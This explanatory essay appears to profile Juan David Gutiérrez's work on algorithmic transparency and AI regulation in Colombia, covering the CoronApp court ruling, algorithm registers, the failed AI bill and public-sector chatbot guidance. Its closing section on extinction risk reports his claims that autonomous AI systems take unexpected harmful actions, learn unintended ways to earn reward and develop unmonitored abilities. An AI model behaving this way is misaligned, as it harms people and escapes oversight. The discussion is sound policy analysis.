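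Disclosing a tool's purpose, price and error rate largely answers the objections about security and gaming, which mostly concern code and exact scoring rules. A hacker learns very little from such facts. A tax office can disclose that it uses a program to select returns, and how often the program flags honest taxpayers, without revealing what triggers an inspection.

Commercial secrecy is harder to accept when software performs a basic public function. In Colombia's 2022 elections, a firm audited the programs that tallied the votes, but confidentiality clauses covered all its findings. Indra, the company behind one of the programs, also had it audited by a cybersecurity firm in its own group, and those results stayed private too. Because voters could not judge the software or the audits, even if the count was perfect, it would have been hard to refute a losing candidate who alleged fraud.

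### The source code of CoronApp

The Constitutional Court considered the security objection in a case about CoronApp, the Colombian government's pandemic app. Users reported their symptoms, and the app could track their location and contact with infected people. Certain workers had to use it for some months. On 6 August 2020 a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui, asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code. The agency refused, arguing that publication would endanger users' personal data and that the app was unfinished. It later added that the code was under copyright.

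Upegui replied that he wanted the code, not the data, and filed a tutela, but he lost twice. The appeal court's technicians confirmed that the code contained no personal data, but warned that publishing it might expose unknown flaws that could give someone access to the data. That was a reasonable worry, given almost 13.5 million downloads by then.

The Constitutional Court held in *Sentencia T-067/25*, dated 26 February 2025, that the authorities had violated Gutiérrez's right to public information. Colombian law lets a public body withhold information to prevent harm only if it proves that the harm is present, probable and specific, and outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The authorities had asserted a danger without proving it. The Court noted that they could have protected the data by storing it separately and restricting access with passwords and other checks.

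It also cited a European Union study of 27 national contact-tracing apps, of which 25 had open source code. This is the best evidence against the agency's position because it shows that many governments with similar apps had judged the risk acceptable, though it does not prove that publication was safe.

The Court told public bodies to start from maximum disclosure and to choose, case by case, the measure that gives the most access without disproportionate harm to other rights. It did not order the state to publish all its code, and it accepted that a meaningful explanation may be better where publication would create a disproportionate risk to national security or reveal business secrets. The Court's approach is close to what Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez had proposed, but has a stronger presumption in favour of openness.

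Gutiérrez was not a party to the case, but the Court cited his 2023 article for the figure of at least 111 automated decision systems in Colombian public bodies, and as one of several sources for its definition of algorithmic transparency. The citations show that the magistrates found the work useful, but not that it changed the outcome, which rested on the authorities' failure to prove harm.

Upegui won four and a half years after his request. The health ministry had replaced CoronApp with another app by the end of 2021, so the ruling came too late for anyone to correct the original while people relied on it. The delay is a strong argument for registers, because a right to request information is much less useful if an agency can refuse and then wait until the software is obsolete.

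### Official registers

Colombia's government had tried to publish registers before the ruling. In 2023 Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez found three, run by the presidency and the technology ministry. The registers listed 28 systems between them, some more than once. A database that Gutiérrez and other researchers published that June drew on about 300 public sources and described 113 systems.

The presidency's register went offline in May 2023, after the government had closed the office that supported it. A former official told the researchers that nobody had renewed the licence for the software that displayed the data. The register had run for more than a year but held only six systems. It was more informative about those six than the academic database usually is, because it gave the cost, funding source and main difficulties of each. Outsiders can find many more systems than agencies choose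 to report, but they depend on the agencies to disclose what they spent.

The same register also gives some support to the objection about the burden of reporting. Officials had to enter the information themselves using a 37-page manual. A small town hall might well prefer to report nothing, especially if nobody checks. A short compulsory form would probably record more systems than a long optional one, and agencies could answer further questions about the riskiest tools.

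Official registers also give limited information about the systems they list. In his 2026 presentation, Gutiérrez reported that he had found 83 registers of public algorithms worldwide, 75 of them active. They usually give a system's name, purpose, status and technical design, but include little about costs, procurement, audits, results or effects. His own team struggles to find much of this missing information in Colombia. A government that copied the usual format would therefore not give citizens enough information to judge whether the systems were worth buying.

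On 30 September 2025, under an order in the CoronApp ruling, Colombia's inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) issued *Estandares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025), which gives public bodies clearer duties. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, public bodies must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use and answer requests for source code with either the code or an explanation of it. Their contractors must also follow the standards. Agencies could use this choice as a loophole by always explaining the code and never publishing it, although the Court's principle of maximum disclosure should count against that.

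Chile's experience suggests that guidance alone will not be enough. Its transparency council, the Consejo para la Transparencia, recommends that public bodies include a section on algorithms in the information they publish. The council's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algoritmica* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it checked nine bodies that had acknowledged in writing that they used automated decision systems, and six had no such section. Nine is a small number, but these bodies could hardly have been keeping their systems secret. Colombia's inspector general could run the same check on the 166 bodies in Gutiérrez's database.

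## His views on AI law, chatbots in public offices and AI risk

Latin American lawmakers have proposed many rules for AI, but few have become law. Gutiérrez and Sebastián Hurtado, a researcher at Los Andes, collect these rules in a third database, alongside the two on public algorithms. Gutiérrez and colleagues report that by 29 May 2025 it held 572 regulatory instruments from 20 countries and territories. A regulatory instrument is a binding act that deals with AI, such as a law, decree or resolution, or a proposal for one. Brazil had 203, Mexico 103, Argentina 74, Colombia 63 and Peru 38.

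New instruments averaged 2.5 a year from 2014 to 2018, about 23 a year from 2019 to 2022, and 181 a year in 2023 and 2024. The last jump came just after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Gutiérrez and colleagues suspect a connection but say nobody has confirmed one. Of the 572 instruments, 473 were bills and only 21 were laws in force.

### How much AI law is in force?

The database also records how much of each text is about AI. AI is central if the main purpose of the text is to regulate it. It is complementary if a broader text has articles or sections on it, as would be the case for a consumer law with a chapter on AI. It is incidental if the text only mentions it briefly, as would be the case for a science budget that names AI once.

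The table leaves out twelve instruments that their sponsors withdrew or that later rules repealed. The pending and shelved figures in the last row are calculated from the totals.

| Place of AI in the text | All | Pending | Shelved | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 353 | 299 | 30 | 22 (6%) |
| Complementary | 125 | 87 | 15 | 19 (15%) |
| Incidental | 94 | 46 | 7 | 35 (37%) |

Only 22 approved instruments were mainly about AI, roughly one per country, so citing 572 as a measure of AI law in the region overstates the amount many times over.

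The approval rates are harder to interpret. Most of the central instruments are recent, so many have not had time to pass. Among instruments that were either approved or shelved, the approval rate was 42 per cent for central ones and 83 per cent for incidental ones, so age does not explain the whole gap. But 54 of the approved instruments are decrees, resolutions and other administrative acts. The database contains only about six drafts of such acts, presumably because agencies seldom publish drafts, whereas a bill is public from the day a legislator files it. The rates therefore do not show that an AI rule will pass more easily as part of a longer bill.

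The database also leaves out general laws that never mention AI but apply to it. Juan Carlos Upegui, for example, won the source code of CoronApp under the ordinary right to public information. A country with no AI law may have other rules that a citizen can use to challenge an algorithm.

Colombia had 20 approved instruments, 14 of which mention AI only incidentally. Four are mainly about AI, presumably including the Superior Council's Agreement on AI in the courts.

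### Who should write the rules?

Colombia does have a national AI plan, the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, which guides the work of ministries. CONPES, the government's economic and social policy council, approved it on 14 February 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy*, the plan runs to 2030 and describes the country as still weak in research, infrastructure, governance, talent and access to data.

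While the plan was a draft, Gutiérrez signed a letter with Fundación Karisma, the press freedom foundation FLIP and other groups. They asked the government for more time, so that civil society could discuss the draft widely and comment on its substance.

He has also tried to organise such discussion through a round table on AI regulation, which he runs with Sandra Ortiz, a law professor at the Universidad Externado. Los Andes and Externado have led it since 2023. The Superior Council of the Judiciary hosted the third session, in February 2024. Universidad de los Andes' *Tercera Mesa Multi-actor sobre Regulación de IA en Colombia* (2024) records his opening argument that debates about AI will be debates about the kind of justice people want, so they must include many kinds of people and organisations. He then sat on a panel with a senator who was steering one of the AI bills.

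Such meetings can supplement a database. At the same session, Ana María Ramos, who works for a magistrate of the Constitutional Court, said that staff still read the tutela files one by one and use PretorIA as a second check. If so, someone still reads the files that the tool fails to label.

About 60 people attended, and about 60 came to the fourth session in May, which Gutiérrez opened with a survey of AI regulation (Universidad de los Andes, 2024). They came from the three branches of government, companies, trade associations, universities and civil society groups. Barrera Moreno, who wrote the record of the seventh session, notes that everyone is expected to take part rather than listen to speeches. The range of institutions is good, but the group is narrower than Gutiérrez's argument implies it should be. The community mothers who protested against BETTO knew things about a government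 algorithm that few officials or lawyers in Bogotá knew, and an afternoon meeting in the capital is not an easy way to reach them.

The round table, the Mesa de trabajo multiactor, also prepared a submission on the government's AI bill after its eleventh session in late October 2025. The submission included later contributions from individual members, including Gutiérrez, the banking association and Bogotá's oversight office.

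### How the Colombian bills failed

The bill in question, number 043 of 2025, came from the Ministry of Science and merged more than thirteen earlier initiatives. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026) explains that it sorted AI systems by the harm they could do:

- It banned systems that manipulate people without their knowledge or give citizens a score for their behaviour. It also banned live facial recognition in public places unless a judge allowed it in an urgent case, such as a search for a missing person.
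- It required strict supervision of systems used in hiring, state subsidies, criminal investigations and predictions of reoffending.
- It left almost everything else with light duties, mainly to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

A new authority led by the ministry would have enforced all this. The European Union's AI law takes the same approach, and a Colombian bill that drew on it had lapsed about a year earlier.

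President Gustavo Petro asked Congress in September 2025 to treat the bill as urgent. The legislators in charge recommended it for a first debate on 4 December, in the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025). The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 because Congress had not voted on it within the time Colombian law allows.

This history complicates Gutiérrez's call for wider participation, which can improve a bill but cannot make a majority vote on it. Consultation takes time, and the bill died because time ran out, but consultation is unlikely to be the main reason because the favourable report was ready six months before the deadline. Congress had also been discussing AI for years. Gutiérrez and colleagues list ten hearings, forums and similar meetings between December 2022 and April 2025, including one on a human rights bill, recorded in the Gaceta del Congreso's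 *Audiencia Pública número 05 de 2024* (2024).

Legislators tried again in July 2026, after the elections. Revista Raya counted at least three new general proposals within a month of the earlier bill's failure, while Lozano's *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (2026) mentions two that were moving through Congress in early October. A lawyer told Semana (*Más controles o más innovación*, 2026) that one of the new texts, bill 025 of 2026, largely repeats the lapsed one but changes principles on local knowledge and free competition. Another lawyer expected President Abelardo de la Espriella's new government not to support it in that form.

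A general AI law does not look close. In November, El Espectador's *El Congreso entra en su recta final* (2026) highlighted a fiscal bill and an anti-terrorism statute among the government's priorities. A narrower bill from the Centro Democrático party, *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026), deals with AI at work.

### The case for waiting

The argument for lighter or later rules is a serious one. Before the bill lapsed, the technology industry's association asked Congress to shelve it because, Lozano reports, 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. A company that uses no AI would have nothing to comply with, so the concern must be about companies that might start using it. A bank can pay lawyers to assess a hiring tool, but a small firm may decide that the tool is not worth the trouble.

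FEDe. Colombia's *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, a commentary on two bills from 2023, similarly warns of an excessive burden on developers, a young and fragile sector in a country with few reported incidents. Vélez Posada (2026), in *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, adds that harm done by AI makes the news, while nobody counts the delay of a medicine as a harm done by regulation.

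The European Union's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 also supports this side. If the richest regulators in the field need more time, Colombia could reasonably wait and copy what works.

These arguments are weaker against the bill Congress actually had. Its strictest rules covered surveillance, policing, hiring and subsidies, and a laboratory looking for a new medicine would mostly have faced light duties. The small number of reported incidents is also poor evidence of safety, because an incident is reported only if someone notices it and has a reason to report it. Revista Raya describes a Facebook page that published 1,146 videos of people generated by AI and drew 384.5 million views. All 50 videos that mentioned De la Espriella praised his government. A journalist uncovered this, though he did not identify who ran the page or link it to the government.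 Facebook had labelled the videos as AI content, yet some viewers thought they were real, so a duty to disclose AI would not have been enough here.

Delaying regulation is hardest to defend for the government's own software, because a family that depends on a subsidy can't switch welfare agencies the way a customer who distrusts a bank's algorithm can switch banks. Congress could regulate public bodies first and wait to regulate small companies until it knows more.

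### Can a country regulate technology it imports?

Gutiérrez argues that Colombia should regulate AI even though it barely has an AI industry. In Noticias RCN's *¿La inteligencia artificial podría causar la extinción humana?* (2026), he said that a country that made no cars would still need traffic lights, a highway code and police, and that Colombia has more than 50 million potential consumers of AI systems. He said Peru and El Salvador already have AI laws, as do Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

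The comparison works well for rules about how AI is used. Colombia does not need an AI industry to decide whether its police may scan faces in a public square, or whether an agency must explain why it refused a subsidy. Peru and El Salvador are his most relevant examples because neither is a major producer of AI. Their laws show that such countries can legislate on AI, but there is not yet evidence that the laws protect anyone.

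It works less well for the design of the technology. A country that imports cars can refuse those without seat belts, but a manufacturer will redesign a car only for a market it does not want to lose. Revista Raya cites an estimate by the UN's trade and development body that the AI market could reach $4.8 trillion in 2033, with investment and knowledge concentrated in a few economies and companies. Colombia alone has little influence over those companies. Latin American states would have more if they set common requirements, but Gutiérrez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that apply across the region.

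Even rules about use are hard to enforce. A legislature can quickly copy Europe's risk categories, but it needs its own inspectors to apply them. A 2024 UN assessment gave Colombia 3.4 out of 5 for its readiness to use AI responsibly, and found gaps in technical skills, computing power, equal access and coordination between institutions. The authority proposed in the lapsed bill would have faced those gaps from the start, with little published information about the state's own systems to work with.

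### Chatbots in public offices

Most of the advice that Gutiérrez wrote for courts also applies to other public offices, and public servants who use chatbots can follow it without waiting for Congress to legislate. Under that advice, officials should give a chatbot only work that they can check, keep personal data out of commercial tools and disclose what they used.

Pulzo's *Congresistas de Colombia usan inteligencia artificial para redactar proposición legislativa* (2026) reports that members of Colombia's Congress used ChatGPT to draft a motion, which led to a debate about ethics and transparency. By Gutiérrez's standards, this use is acceptable if the members knew what they wanted to propose and checked every fact and citation, but they should also have told their colleagues.

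The official advice for the executive branch is Gobierno de Colombia's *Uso responsable de la IA*, an ethics guide the president's office prepared for national public bodies. Its advice matches Gutiérrez's views on many points. Drawing on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, it says that a person or legal entity must always answer for a decision made with AI, that humans must make decisions with irreversible effects, and that people must be able to understand and challenge the results. It also asks agencies to protect personal data from the design stage.

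The guide starts from the need to adopt AI, calling its strategic adoption imperative and warning that Colombia could fall behind. Gutiérrez's first standard, informed use, is instead about whether the tool suits the task at all. An agency that assumes it must adopt AI may not look hard at cheaper alternatives. Ramos made this point at the round table when she suggested that offices check whether they already own a tool that would do the job before building a new one.

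The guide describes itself as a step towards binding rules, and it cites a UNESCO-supported assessment that found an urgent need for them, including a revision of the 2012 data protection law. While the general bills are stalled, the executive could at least turn the guide's main duties into instructions for its own staff. The Superior Council did much the same for the courts without waiting for a law.

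### His comments on extinction

In July 2026 Gutiérrez was still talking about people misusing AI. He explained in a television interview how criminals use it to impersonate someone convincingly, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Experto advierte cómo evitar estafas con inteligencia artificial y clonación de voz*.

In September, Gutiérrez talked about AI systems that misbehave without being told to. An engineer had resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, and had warned about how AI companies handle risk. Noticias RCN asked Gutiérrez whether AI could cause human extinction. By its account, he answered that the probability of AI wiping out much of humanity is greater than zero, but gave no figure. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could also accept that claim, so it does not show that he predicts a catastrophe.

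Universidad de los Andes' *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial extinguir a la humanidad?* quotes Gutiérrez as saying that current AI systems have some autonomy to pursue goals that people set. He said companies now give these systems so much autonomy, and access to resources to exercise it, that they behave in ways the companies did not expect and take actions that could do real harm.

He also pointed to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results and penalising others. A system trained this way can learn any method that earns the reward, including one its developers never thought of. Gutiérrez added that the systems can now generate their own test environments, and so may develop abilities that nobody is monitoring.

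For an AI system's unexpected behaviour to lead to human extinction, the system would need the means to do damage on an enormous scale, and people would have to fail to stop it. Gutiérrez's remarks support concern about unexpected behaviour more than any particular view of those two further conditions.

Even so, they go well beyond his earlier concerns. Judge Padilla erred because he trusted a chatbot too much, and BETTO did harm because officials relied on it. Better training or an audit could have helped in both cases, but neither is much use if a system does damage before its output reaches a user. The risk categories in Colombia's lapsed bill would not have helped much either, because they depend on what a system is used for, and dangerous behaviour can appear while a company is still testing the system.

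He complained that serious incidents had become public only months after they happened, and he asked for independent monitoring so that the public does not depend on what companies choose to share. This remedy is closer to his earlier work, in which he made the same demand of governments that kept their algorithms hidden. Colombia cannot inspect a laboratory in California, but its public bodies could refuse to buy from suppliers that do not promise to report serious incidents promptly.
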